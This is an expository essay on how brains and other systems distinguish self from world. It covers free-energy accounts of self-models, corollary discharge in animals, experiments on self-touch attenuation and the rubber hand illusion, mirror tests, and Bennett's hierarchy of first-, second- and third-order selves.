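Hohwy and John Michael extend the hypothesis beyond the body. They see a self-model as a theory or narrative about the causes within oneself and their regularities on several time scales, which together describe what kind of agent one is. A woman who finds herself in the kitchen at midnight might explain this by her hunger, her habit of skipping dinner, and being someone who cannot leave work unfinished. Each cause lasts longer than the one before and helps explain it.

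Limanowski and Blankenburg note that earlier theories based self-awareness on matching a movement's predicted results with its actual ones, whereas the free energy account lets any kind of sensory information contribute to a self. A heartbeat, for example, is evidence about oneself even though it is involuntary. Bennett's causal identity would exclude it, because the heart beats whether one is intervening or only watching.

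The same reasoning can also lead a person to infer a common cause other than themselves. Someone who hears barking, sees scratches on the door and smells wet fur can infer that a single dog caused all three. Limanowski and Blankenburg reply that the body is special because it is the only object that constantly supplies signals from inside, and the only one on which a person normally both sees and feels a touch. That would identify the right object, but a person can do that without recognizing it as themselves. Oedipus, for example, was looking for the man who killed Laius and didn't know that he was that man.

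For the remaining step, Limanowski and Blankenburg draw on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that a system cannot recognise its self-model as a model. On his view, the system takes the content of the model to be itself, without separately discovering that the body in the model is "me". This describes the result well but does not specify which models would produce it. A robot that cannot inspect its software also cannot recognise its stored arm length as a model.

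### Strange particles and the fish that does not know it swims

Friston and colleagues try to derive the missing step from the physics by asking what kinds of thing a Markov blanket can enclose. They call any such thing a *particle*, whatever its size. A particle is *active* if it has active states and *inert* if it has none. A *conservative* particle is active and large enough for random jolts to average out, so it responds to its surroundings in a regular way.

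A *strange* particle is a conservative particle whose active states have no direct influence on its internal ones. The inside still drives the actions, but it receives no direct report of them and can learn about them only through their effects on the senses. The beliefs of the two kinds therefore differ:

ordinary: q(external) = p(external | sensory, active)

strange: q(external, active) = p(external, active | sensory)

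In the second line, the particle's own action becomes one of the hidden causes it has to infer, along with everything in the outside world. This looks like a derivation of the self, and Friston and colleagues describe a sense of selfhood, an "I" that follows from beliefs about "my" actions.

A simulated arm that writes illustrates the idea. Its internal states predict that a series of points will attract the finger, and they predict the resulting sensations in the joints. The active states then apply whatever force makes these predictions come true, and the arm produces a line of looping letters. The model contains no representation of a decision to write, only expectations about how the finger will move.

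One internal variable in this simulation became active during downward strokes, both when the system was writing and, after a slight delay, when it received only the sight of the movement, as if it were watching someone else write. Friston and colleagues compare this to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees the same action. Because the variable responds to a downstroke whoever makes it, the system cannot use it alone to distinguish its own writing from someone else's.

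Friston and colleagues acknowledge the problem with another example of a fish. An observer sees the fish hunting for food, but if the fish is a strange particle, it believes that the water happens to carry it in a way that delivers food to its mouth. It has beliefs about its movements but is unaware that it causes them. Friston's 2018 essay concluded that modelling the consequences of one's actions implies self-consciousness "because I am the author of my actions". That is hard to reconcile with the fish, which is also the author of its swimming but is unaware of it.

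In *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024) explain that the fish has beliefs about its actions and the water but none about its own internal states, so it cannot form a belief about how those states relate to its actions. They propose adding a second level whose states encode beliefs about the first. They call a particle with beliefs about its own beliefs *metacognitive*.

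In the passive form, the higher level learns about the lower one only through the senses they share, as when a person who can no longer taste coffee begins to wonder what is wrong. In the active form, the higher level has its own blanket inside the particle and can adjust the lower level's beliefs, for example by changing how confidently they are held. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa call this a mental action and liken it to attention. Molapour and colleagues suggest that a minimal sense of self would be redundant without this kind of control.

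A metacognitive particle can hold a joint belief about its lower-level internal states and its actions, and Sandved-Smith and Da Costa identify this belief with the *sense of agency*. They measure its strength by *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one would reveal about the other. Suppose a person intends to lift a finger half the time, and the finger rises half the time. If the person believes that the finger rises exactly when they intend it to, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they believe that intention and movement match 80% of the time, it is about 0.28 bits, and if they believe the two are unrelated, it is zero.

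The measure does not distinguish seeing from doing, because mutual information is high whenever two things go together, for whatever reason. A bus passenger who reads the same road signs as the driver may form the intention to turn left just before every left turn, and would score a full bit without touching the wheel. Perhaps the passenger would feel in control, and the measure would then capture the feeling correctly. But that feeling would still not be a belief that the intention caused the turn, which is what the fish lacked.

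The fish also probably doesn't need beliefs about beliefs. Friston and colleagues allow that it could learn to associate particular nerve signals with their sensory consequences and so become aware that it can control them. Bennett's learner identifies itself in a similar way, through its feeling of effort. In Friston's scheme, a feeling of effort could be an ordinary sensory state. A strange particle with muscle receptors might therefore acquire an intervention tag, and even a first-order self, without a second level. The metacognitive particle also has a belief that its own inner states cause its actions.

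A system cannot keep adding levels indefinitely, because each new level makes the model more complex and must improve its predictions enough to justify that complexity. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa conjecture that every such system has a "cognitive core", an innermost set of beliefs that no other belief represents, and that its self-model is therefore always incomplete.

So far these particles are mainly theoretical. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa leave the exact conditions for them, and numerical simulations of their beliefs, to later work. They offer a testable prediction about an existing experiment in which people try to discover which of several moving squares on a screen they control. The mutual information should track how people behave as they find out.

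### Does the principle describe anything that persists?

If everything that lasts minimises surprise, the principle doesn't seem to explain anything specific to minds. Friston accepts much of this. He calls his account deflationary and describes its application to evolution as a mathematical truism. A truism can still be useful, as the theory of evolution is, but we cannot use this one to determine which lasting things have self-models, because the oil drop satisfies it as well as the fish does.

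Friston and colleagues offer two replies. One is that the principle only implies that a system looks *as if* it is inferring the causes of its sensations. The internal states are hidden behind the blanket, so nobody can observe whether any inference takes place. This protects the principle from refutation, but if the inferences are only as-if, so is the self derived from them. Calling internal states hidden is also odd in the case of brains, since neuroscientists routinely record activity inside them. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, for example, suggest looking for nested blankets in brain imaging data.

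The other reply restricts any claim about minds to active particles, because an observer could detect inference only through active states. This excludes inert things, such as the interior of a black hole, but still includes a household thermostat, which acts on the room without modelling the world or distinguishing itself from it. Friston and colleagues themselves compare the behaviour of conservative particles to that of a thermostat.

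A more technical objection concerns the step from having a blanket to having beliefs. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai argued in *A technical critique of some parts of the free energy principle* (2021) that the original derivation fails without extra assumptions. The 2022 version makes one condition explicit, that different blanket histories must go with different internal histories, and its defenders expect many systems to meet it. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa go further and define the two ideas separately. They call anything with a blanket a particle, and call it a *cognitive* particle if its internal states also encode beliefs about the outside. This is an improvement, but it means existence alone no longer guarantees inference.

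Spector and Graham (2022) object that the free energy principle does not identify the variables needed to understand how a brain works. It does not identify those needed to understand the self either. Finding out whether a bee represents its own wingspan requires studying bees, because the principle is compatible with either answer.

### Who draws the boundary?

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with probabilities. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains this original use with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat may cause movement in the house, and either movement or a power surge may set off the alarm. The blanket of the variable "movement" consists of its causes (the burglar and the cat), its effects (the alarm) and the other causes of those effects (the power surge). Someone who knows the values of these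 four variables can ignore the rest of the network when estimating whether anything moved, even though the four do not form a physical boundary around the movement.

Bruineberg and colleagues call this a *Pearl blanket*. It belongs to a model, and a different model of the same house would have different blankets. They use *Friston blanket* for the supposedly real boundary between an agent and its environment, such as a cell membrane. They think much of the literature moves from Pearl blankets to Friston blankets without argument. A scientist can use a model with blankets to make inferences about a cell, which they call inference *with* a model. Concluding that the cell itself makes inferences from behind its blanket, which they call inference *within* a model, requires further philosophical premises that the success of the mathematics does not supply.

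Other commentators disagree about how serious this problem is. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about reality from a modelling tool, but they see a continuum between the two uses rather than the sharp divide that Bruineberg and colleagues describe. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) is harsher and argues that Friston blankets would not achieve what their supporters want even if one accepted them.

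The objection is serious for any attempt to derive a self from a Markov blanket. A modeller might draw a blanket around a driver's brain, the driver's whole body, or the driver and the car together. If all three meet the definition, the mathematics does not determine which one is the self.

*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) proposes that the agent itself has to determine where its Markov blanket lies. The argument begins with the difference between observing and intervening, which loose definitions of the blanket obscure. To work out what its actions have done, an agent needs a causal representation of the world, its own boundary, and its relationship with the world. The blanket's location therefore depends on how the agent represents it. A driver who hears a crunch while reversing has to work out whether the car hit something or something hit the car, and for that purpose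 the boundary runs along the bumper. When the same driver gets out and feels a sharp pain in one foot, the boundary runs along the skin.

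## How do animals tell their own movements and bodies from the rest of the world?

A fly must distinguish its own movement from the world's while it is still turning. Biologists call the sensory input that an animal causes by moving *reafference*, and input with outside causes *exafference*. Some of the earliest evidence of how animals separate the two came from experiments that disrupted this ability.

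### A fly with its head upside down

When the scenery around a blowfly slides to the right, the fly turns right to keep its view steady. If the fly turns left of its own accord, the scenery also slides right across its eyes, and the reflex should turn it back. Yet flies do turn voluntarily, so either the fly switches the reflex off while it turns, or its brain subtracts the motion that the turn should produce and the reflex responds only to the remainder.

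In 1950 the German researchers Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the visual flow. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020) report in *A History of Corollary Discharge* that once the fly began to turn in either direction, it kept circling. A reflex that was switched off could not have caused this, but a reflex driven by the actual flow minus the predicted flow could. For example, if rightward flow is positive and a left turn normally produces a flow of +10, the brain predicts +10 and the remainder is zero. With the head upside down, the same turn produces −10, so the remainder is −10 − 10 = −20. The reflex responds as if the world were moving left, and turns the fly further left.

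The American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry published a similar experiment in the same year. He rotated one eye of a swellfish by 180 degrees, covered the other eye, and saw the same circling. He then removed different parts of the brain, and the circling stopped only when he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry concluded that this is where signals from the eye meet signals about the fish's own movements, which he called *corollary discharge*. The term now covers any signal that derives from a motor command and affects how the brain processes sensation. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's term, *efference copy*, refers more narrowly to a signal that cancels the expected input.

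Neither experiment recorded such a signal, and ordinary feedback is easy to mistake for one. Some visual neurons in crayfish, for example, stop responding while the animal moves its eyes, but they also stop when an experimenter moves the eyes and there is no motor command to copy. To isolate a corollary discharge, researchers have to block the movement and see whether the command alone still has an effect.

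A male field cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together, and the song exceeds 100 decibels at the source. Its ears, on its front legs, are fully exposed to the noise. Poulet and Hedwig cut all the relevant nerves except the auditory ones, so that the cricket's nervous system produced the rhythm of a song without any sound or movement. Inhibition still reached the hearing neurons in time with the rhythm. In *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge* (2006), they traced this inhibition to a single neuron. Activating the neuron suppressed the hearing neurons, and silencing it during song removed the inhibition. The neuron plays no part in producing the song, and its inhibition leaves a singing cricket able to respond to outside sounds.

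Crickets also have hairs at the rear that detect the rush of air from an approaching predator, and singing disturbs these too. *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons in the singing field cricket* reports that the wind-sensitive neurons are inhibited as the wings open, whereas the known neuron fires as they close, so a second pathway must exist. The cricket has at least two separate signals for one act, and neither finding requires that they combine anywhere in its nervous system into anything like "I am singing". Bennett's suggestion that a system might construct several unconnected identities for itself may apply to some real animals.

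### One pulse, three treatments

Animals can sometimes use the signals they cause themselves instead of discarding them. The mormyrids, a family of African fish, produce brief electric pulses from an organ near the tail. Each pulse helps one of the fish's electric senses but interferes with two others. A corollary discharge blocks the response to the fish's own pulse in the pathway that detects other fish's pulses, but strengthens it in the pathway that detects nearby objects by how they distort the fish's own pulse.

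A third pathway detects the faint electric fields of prey. The fish's own pulse disturbs this pathway's receptors for about a tenth of a second, so blocking their signals each time would hide too much. The neuroscientist Curtis Bell found that the brain learns to subtract the disturbance instead. He paralysed a fish, which silenced its electric organ but not the brain's commands to it, and delivered an artificial electric stimulus with each command. Neurons in this pathway responded strongly at first but far less after several minutes. When Bell removed the stimulus, the command alone produced a response shaped roughly like the original turned upside down. This "negative image" faded as the commands continued without the stimulus.

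The experiment shows that an animal can learn how its actions affect its senses without anyone labelling its experiences as interventions or observations. The presence or absence of the command provides the label. Bennett's definition of causal identity requires such a label but could not supply it.

As growth and hormones change the fish's body, the timing of its pulse also changes. According to Neuroscience News' *Single Brain Hub Coordinates Sensory Predictions Across Changing Bodies*, one small nucleus in the brain adjusts the corollary discharge to match. Fukutomi and Carlson's wiring diagram shows this nucleus feeding two of the three pathways, so one correction can serve more than one skill, as the arm length stored in the robot's software does. This makes the nucleus a candidate for a very small explicit self-model, though it represents only timing.

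### Why people can't tickle themselves

Researchers who study human movement have developed the fly's subtraction into a scheme called the *comparator model*. *Temporal adaptation of sensory attenuation for self-touch* sets out the steps:

1. An *inverse model* works out a command that should achieve the intended movement.
2. The command goes to the muscles, and a copy of it goes to a *forward model*, which predicts the resulting sensation.
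3. The movement produces an actual sensation, and the brain compares it with the prediction.
4. If the two match, the sensation feels weaker. A mismatch suggests an outside cause.

If u is the command, ŝ(u) the predicted sensation and s the actual one, the comparison is

e = s − ŝ(u)

If the brain weakens only the sensations it has accurately predicted, as this model proposes, people should be able to tickle themselves by making the results of their movements less predictable. *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, 1999) tested this with two robots. Participants moved one robot's arm with their left hand, and the other robot reproduced the movement by stroking their right palm with soft foam. They rated this as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than when a robot made the same strokes on its own.

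The experimenters then delayed the strokes by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. The tickle ratings rose steadily as the delay increased from zero to 200 milliseconds. They also rose as the experimenters rotated the direction of the strokes by 30, 60 and 90 degrees relative to the hand's movement. The left hand made the same movement throughout and the right palm received the same kind of touch, so neither moving nor being busy with a task can explain the difference. After enough practice with a constant delay, people find delayed touches less ticklish and immediate touches more ticklish.

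*The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 1999) reports a brain-scanning study of six volunteers that looked for the source of the prediction. Areas of the cortex that process touch were less active when the volunteers moved the foam themselves than when an experimenter did. Activity in the cerebellum correlated with activity in these areas only when the touch was self-produced. This fits the idea that the cerebellum supplies the forward model, but correlations in six people can't show that it does.

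Force is easier to measure than ticklishness. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's left index finger. A motor started each exchange with a force of 0.25 newtons. Each person was told to return exactly the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force still rose by an average of 38% per turn. At that rate, eight turns would raise 0.25 newtons to about 3.3, or 13 times the original force.

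Twelve other people then took part alone. A motor pressed on each person's left index finger, and they tried to match the force by pressing on that finger with their right index finger. They consistently pressed too hard, as if their own force felt about half as strong as the motor's. They were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor.

The joystick result is hard to reconcile with the view that the comparator explains the idea "I did that". A person who pushes the joystick causes the force on their left finger just as a person who presses directly does, and presumably knows it. But the force feels almost as strong as one from outside, so the comparator here marks only some of the sensations that a person causes.

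In *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive* (Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert, 2006), ten people tapped with the right index finger on a sensor fixed above the left one, and a motor immediately tapped the left finger. They compared this tap with a second one of varying strength. The first tap felt only 0.71 times as strong as it was, compared with 0.95 times when it came half a second late. On a few trials, the experimenters secretly moved the sensor away, so the right finger met only air. The tap on the left finger still felt weak, at 0.73 times its actual strength. The brain had evidently reduced the sensation in advance because it wrongly predicted that the right finger would make contact.

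Ten other people made the same movements without the sensor ever being there. Each swing of the right finger reliably produced a tap on the left one. Although these people caused every tap and could have predicted it, they felt the taps at about full strength. The weakening seems to require an expectation that one part of the body is about to touch another.

Bays and colleagues point out that electric fish learn to cancel an electrical stimulus that accompanies a certain phase of a tail bend, even when an experimenter is bending the tail. The fish's brain cancels what it can predict, whether or not the fish caused it. So whether a sensation is cancelled doesn't always show whether the animal caused it.

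Some researchers have questioned whether prediction weakens touch. They argue that predictions sharpen perception, and that self-touch feels weak only because both hands receive a touch at once. In one experiment that seemed to support them, a touch felt stronger than usual when the active hand moved without touching anything. Job and Kilteni (2023) responded with three preregistered experiments in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*. In the first, thirty people felt a weaker touch when their fingers met, but when the active finger touched nothing, the touch felt as strong as it did when they kept still.

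The second experiment, with thirty new people, suggested that the apparent strengthening came from the earlier study's different baseline, in which people prepared to move and then held back. Touch feels weaker than normal in that state, so an ordinary touch seems strong by comparison. There is also evidence against the claim that double touch is responsible for the weakening. *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena* notes that simultaneous touches on both hands do not weaken the sensation if the person makes no voluntary movement.

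### When a rubber hand feels like one's own

The comparator needs a command, so it can't explain how a person recognises a hand that is lying still. The standard way to study this is the *rubber hand illusion*, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1998. A participant's hand lies behind a screen, with a rubber hand in view beside it. An experimenter strokes both hands in synchrony with paintbrushes. Many participants soon report that the rubber hand feels like their own. When they point to their hidden hand, they tend to point too close to the rubber one, an error called *proprioceptive drift*. If someone threatens the rubber hand, the participants' skin conducts electricity better, a sign of arousal.

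One explanation is that the brain is deciding whether what it sees and what it feels have the same cause. Let C = 1 mean that a single hand causes both, and C = 2 that there are two separate causes. If s stands for all the relevant signals (where the hand looks and feels to be, and when the strokes look and feel to happen), Bayes' rule gives

p(C=1 | s) = p(s | C=1) p(C=1) / [p(s | C=1) p(C=1) + p(s | C=2) (1 − p(C=1))]

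The prior p(C=1) reflects the experience that a hand-shaped object in front of one's shoulder is usually one's own. The likelihood p(s | C=1) is high when the signals agree.

For an example, take only the timing of the strokes, and suppose the brain registers a gap of 300 milliseconds between the seen touch and the felt one. Chancel, Ehrsson and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership*, estimated from participants' answers that the prior is about 0.8 and that the brain's error in timing such a gap has a standard deviation of about 116 milliseconds. I will assume that gaps between unrelated touches have a true spread of 320 milliseconds around zero, to which the brain adds its own error. A gap of 300 milliseconds then has a probability density of 0.000121 per millisecond if there is one cause and 0.000795 if there are two, so

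p(C=1 | 300 ms) = (0.000121 × 0.8) / (0.000121 × 0.8 + 0.000795 × 0.2) ≈ 0.38

The brain should lean towards two separate causes. But if the participant sees the rubber hand less clearly, the timing error rises to about 178 milliseconds, and the brain can more easily attribute a gap of this size to error. The table shows the results for three gaps.

| Registered gap | One cause, clear view | One cause, noisy view |
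|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 300 ms | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 500 ms | 0.003 | 0.29 |

The account therefore predicts that a poor view makes the illusion more common when the strokes don't match. This is also why people more easily mistake a partner's hand for their own in the dark.

The same reasoning explains why the drift is only partial. The brain's best estimate of the hand's position is an average of the estimates under the two hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the rubber hand is 16 centimetres from the real one and the probability of a single cause is 0.25. Because vision is so precise, the single-cause estimate is almost exactly at the rubber hand, and the felt position should shift by about 4 centimetres. As Limanowski and Blankenburg observe, people usually place the hidden hand several centimetres closer to the rubber one but not on top of it.

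### Testing the one-cause account

Samad, Chung and Shams (2015), in *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference*, realised that the causal account predicts the illusion can occur without synchronised stroking, which most researchers had thought necessary. If the rubber hand is close enough to the real one, their positions alone could make a single cause likely.

One experiment tested 84 students in four groups of 21, three of which saw a rubber hand. Before any stroking, 73% of those who saw it agreed that it felt like their hand. The felt position of the real hand drifted significantly in all three of these groups, including one that received no strokes, but most after synchronised stroking. It did not drift significantly in the group that saw no rubber hand.

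In a second experiment, the experimenter pretended to cut a finger of the rubber hand with scissors. For one group of 17, the hand lay in a natural position, and 88% reported that it felt like theirs. For another group, it hung from a shelf about a metre away, and participants typically disagreed strongly that it felt like theirs. A third group saw no rubber hand, and the experimenter pretended to cut empty space. Skin responses to the pretend cut were larger in the first group than in either of the others.

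These results support the prediction, but the simulations behind it are less convincing. Samad and colleagues assumed that people feel the position of a hidden hand with a standard deviation of 15 millimetres. A rubber hand 16 centimetres from the real one is more than ten standard deviations away, which should make a single cause almost impossible. Their model can still rate a single cause as more likely because it assumes that unrelated objects are spread over such a wide range that two of them would rarely be as close as 16 centimetres. The model's prediction that the illusion fades at about 30 centimetres depends on this range, so its agreement with the observed limit of 27.5 centimetres is weaker evidence than it looks.

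Chancel and colleagues tested the account on individuals. Fifteen people felt taps on their own hidden hand and saw taps on a rubber hand, then said after each trial whether the rubber hand felt like theirs. The felt and seen taps were up to half a second apart, in either order, and special glasses added visual noise to some trials. When the taps were simultaneous, people said the rubber hand felt like theirs 94% of the time. When the rubber hand was tapped half a second after the real one, they said so 10% of the time with a clear view and 29% with the most noise, as the account predicts.

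The main alternative was a simpler rule, in which the rubber hand feels like one's own if the gap seems shorter than a fixed length, however poor the view. The Bayesian model predicted the answers only slightly better overall, scoring 0.62 against the simpler rule's 0.60 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. The experiment is good evidence that people weigh timing, but weaker evidence that they adjust for uncertainty according to Bayes' rule.

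The participants also judged whether the two taps were simultaneous. The prior probability of a common cause was lower for this task (0.65) than for ownership (0.83), so people can notice that the taps don't match and still feel that the hand is theirs. People with a high prior in one task tended to have a high prior in the other.

A more general objection is that participants may report what they think the experimenter wants. Peter Lush reported in 2020 that people who only learn about the procedure expect synchronised stroking to produce more drift and stronger skin responses, the measures researchers use to back up what participants say. Lush and colleagues also found that people who respond readily to hypnotic suggestion report stronger illusions. Henrik Ehrsson and colleagues replied in 2022 that suggestibility did not predict the difference between synchronised and unsynchronised stroking,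 which is the usual sign of the illusion.

Chancel and colleagues accept that such expectations could have inflated their estimated prior. Expectations seem less likely to explain the effect of visual noise, since participants would have to guess that a worse view was supposed to make a mismatched hand feel more like theirs. Samad and colleagues' finding is more open to this objection, because a person who sees a rubber hand where their own should be, and is asked whether it feels like theirs, can easily guess what the experiment is about.

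Even if the causal account is correct, sensations can share a cause other than oneself, as with the barking dog. Psychologists use the same formula to explain why a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy. The inference can add a new object to a body that the brain already treats as its own, but it doesn't explain how the brain came to treat any body that way. In some patients, ownership and control can also occur separately, which suggests that the brain doesn't determine both at once.

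### Which animals make the distinction?

Merker argued in 2005 that an animal's every movement disturbs its senses, because its eyes and other receptors are mounted on parts that bend and swivel. He proposed that consciousness arose among mobile animals with centralised brains because it gives them a stable world in which to decide what to do, with the effects of their own movement already removed. Removing these effects can be simple, since a single neuron protects a cricket's hearing. If Merker is right, consciousness must have arisen because animals needed to combine many such corrections into one picture for making decisions.

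Crapse and Sommer, in *Corollary discharge across the animal kingdom* (2008), describe surviving species' solution as remarkably uniform. Corollary discharge occurs in roundworms, insects, crustaceans, molluscs, fish and mammals. Its use is often obvious. A sea slug would recoil from its own food if a signal from its feeding circuit did not suppress its withdrawal reflex. A crayfish escapes danger by flipping its tail, and without a similar signal, one flip could trigger another.

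All these animals are bilaterians, the group whose bodies have a left and a right side at some stage of life. Jékely and colleagues report that nobody has found a corollary discharge in a sponge, a jellyfish or a comb jelly. One explanation they offer is that an animal that repeats one swimming motion can adapt permanently to its effects, without a signal indicating which action is under way. Alternatively, the signals may exist but remain undetected, in which case they suggest the best place to look would be jellyfish with elaborate gravity organs or eyes.

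Some animals solve part of the problem with the shape of their bodies. The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* swims by beating tiny hairs, which drives water past its body. Some of its flow sensors are at the front of the head, at a point where its swimming leaves the water still, so they should respond mainly to currents from elsewhere. Their position gives the larva much of the benefit of a corollary discharge without any internal signal.

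In other animals, the signal reflects how the body moves. When a fish stops swimming, it keeps gliding, and water still flows over the sensors along its sides. The corollary discharge can continue through the glide, whereas a plain copy of the command would end too soon. The signal has to allow for the fish's momentum, so the circuit carries some information about the fish's body, at least implicitly.

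### Mirrors, photographs and body size

Mirror tests require more of an animal. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup put red marks on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees, where they could not feel the marks or see them without a mirror. The chimpanzees ignored the marks until they saw themselves in a mirror, and then touched them. The monkeys he tested did not touch their marks even when they had a mirror. Human infants usually begin to pass similar tests between 18 and 24 months of age.

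In 2019, Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, could pass the mirror test. For decades, few animals other than great apes had seemed able to. The fish scraped their throats after seeing a brown mark there in a mirror, but not when the mark was transparent or there was no mirror. Sceptics objected that the mark resembled a parasite, which these fish are primed to notice. Kohda's group replied in 2022 that the test worked because of this resemblance, since the fish ignored blue and green marks. If so, some species may have failed mirror tests because the mark did not interest them.

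The evidence from insects is more limited. Marie-Claire and Roger Cammaerts reported in 2015 that ants with a blue dot on the face tried to clean it off in front of a mirror, but ants with a dot of their own colour did not. The result has had little independent follow-up, so it is only tentative evidence. The bumblebees that judge gaps by their own wingspan are a better example of insect behaviour that reflects the animal's own body.

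Passing the mirror test shows that an animal can connect an image with its own body. In 2024 Taiga Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues tested whether cleaner wrasse retain anything from seeing themselves in the mirror. They showed the fish photographs of unfamiliar wrasse 10% larger or smaller than themselves. Size usually decides fights in this species. Fish that had never seen a mirror attacked both photographs. After passing the mirror test, they attacked the smaller fish but held back from the larger one, even without checking the mirror again. The researchers concluded that the fish had formed a mental image of their own size. A simpler possibility is that they had learned from the mirror what a fish small enough to beat looks like, but that would still be knowledge about themselves that they could use later.

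### What the pattern says about need

Corollary discharge is widespread among animals with many ways of moving, and nobody has found it in those with few, which seems to support the need claim. But the number of species is a poor measure of the evidence, because if the bilaterians' common ancestor already had a corollary discharge, all the species that inherited it count as one case. The differences between their circuits may mean that some evolved separately, which would make the evidence stronger. The signal may also seem absent in jellyfish only because researchers have not looked hard enough.

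The signal is also not a self-model. Need might explain why so many animals discount the effects of their own movements, but something else may explain why a few form a reusable representation of themselves. Knowing their own size would always have helped cleaner wrasse in fights, but they did not apply this knowledge to the photographs until they had learned it from a mirror. Reefs have no mirrors, so natural selection can hardly have favoured recognising oneself in one. The ability is more likely a by-product of other useful abilities, such as recognising other fish and noticing parasites.

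Animals that give up moving would provide a better test. A sea squirt swims as a larva, then attaches to a rock for life. If biologists found that the larvae have a corollary discharge for swimming and that related species that never swim have lost it, ancestry could not explain the difference, but need probably would. They would still have to find out whether the larva ever had any representation of itself beyond that signal.

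## Is attributing causes to one's own body enough for self-awareness?

If attributing causes to one's own body is enough for self-awareness, even a singing cricket has some self-awareness. Bennett holds that self-awareness only begins with attribution. In his hierarchy of selves, attributing events to oneself is the lowest level, and self-awareness comes at the next level up.

### The ladder of selves

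Bennett and colleagues sort things into six stages, with a rock, a protozoan, a nematode worm, a housefly, a cat and a human being as examples. The protozoan has only hard-wired responses. The nematode can learn, but they think there is nothing it is like to be one. They think experience begins at the housefly's stage, with a first-order self.

Their argument starts from *valence*, the attraction or repulsion that natural selection has built into an organism's responses. An organism that learns builds its categories from valence. Hunger and thirst, for instance, might be equally bad overall but differ in their patterns of attraction and repulsion within the body. Every learned category, including the first-order self, therefore has its own quality. Because the first-order self is part of everything the organism does, they conclude that this self is what it is like to be that organism.

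The doubtful step is from valence to feeling. Glucose attracts a bacterium, yet the paper places single cells below the stage at which experience begins. Another passage, however, grants some basic experience to all living systems. If valence alone involves no feeling, the feeling has to come from a tag that marks events as self-caused, and it is unclear why adding that information would produce it. Bennett grants that his theorems do not give sufficient conditions for experience.

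A *second-order self* is one party's model of how another party models it. Ravens may have one. A raven that notices a rival watching will pretend to hide food in one place, then move it elsewhere once the rival can't see. It seems to predict what the rival will make of its behaviour. A *third-order self* nests two more views. For an agent a and an audience b, the three levels are

first: c[a]  second: c[ba]  third: c[baba]

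All of these are representations inside a. The bracketed letters list the nested views from left to right, so c[ba] is a's model of b's model of a.

Bennett and colleagues link the second level to self-awareness through the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of meaning. According to Grice, what a speaker means is what the speaker intends the listener to understand. The speaker therefore has to predict how the listener will interpret the words, which requires seeing itself from outside. Bennett and colleagues argue that information is available for report, in the human sense, only to a creature that can see itself this way. On their account, a housefly would have experiences but no self-awareness. The third level adds a self that persists through time and can make commitments. They attribute this level to humans and perhaps to Australian magpies.

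### Test messages and keyboards

Bennett supports the second level with a proof about a speaker that has to convey a 0 or a 1 to a listener. The listener either reads signals literally or reverses them, with equal probability. The speaker succeeds at most half the time if it can't use any response from the listener, but it can always succeed if it can first send one test signal and see how the listener decodes it. If the listener decodes a test 0 as 1, the speaker then sends the opposite of what it means.

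His second experiment uses larger alphabets. The listener's code is one of several random rearrangements of the alphabet, and the speaker may send short test messages, or probes, before the real one. The table shows how often the real message got through when the speaker sent either no probes or two.

| Speaker's method | Listener's code stays fixed | Listener's code can change |
|---|---|---|
| No probes, assumes the code from training | 0.185 | 0.282 |
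| Random probes | 0.845 | 0.846 |
| Most informative probes | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Already knows the code | 0.961 | 0.959 |

The speaker without probes does so badly in the fixed condition because the code it learned in training is always wrong there. When the code can change, the learned code is occasionally right.

Suppose someone using a computer abroad doesn't know which of several keyboard layouts it has. Pressing two well-chosen keys will probably reveal which one it is. The typist is doing what the speaker does in the simulation, and the numbers would be the same if Bennett had called the listener a keyboard. But a keyboard has no view of the typist, so a record of how it responds is not a model of how it sees the typist.

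Bennett and colleagues call the variable that stores the listener's mode the smallest possible second-order self. The proof shows that the speaker needs it, but the variable counts as a self only by their definition. The experiment demonstrates the value of conditioning on feedback. A speaker with a richer model of the listener's view could also use that model to predict, for example, that a listener who has caught it lying will distrust its next message. The ravens are more promising evidence because their behaviour depends on what a rival can see, though a raven might simply have learned that food hidden when others are present tends to disappear.

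### Promises and binding moves

The argument for the third level concerns trust. Suppose a customer can pay a builder in advance. If the builder does the work, each gains 1. If the builder takes the money and disappears, the builder gains 2 and the customer loses 1. If the customer doesn't pay, neither gains anything. Once paid, the builder does better by disappearing, so a customer who foresees this will not pay. A promise doesn't help, because it doesn't change these amounts.

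If the builder pays c to set up an account that releases the money only when the work is finished, the builder can no longer disappear with the money. The customer therefore pays, and the builder ends up with 1 − c, which is better than nothing as long as c is less than 1. Bennett proves a theorem of this form.

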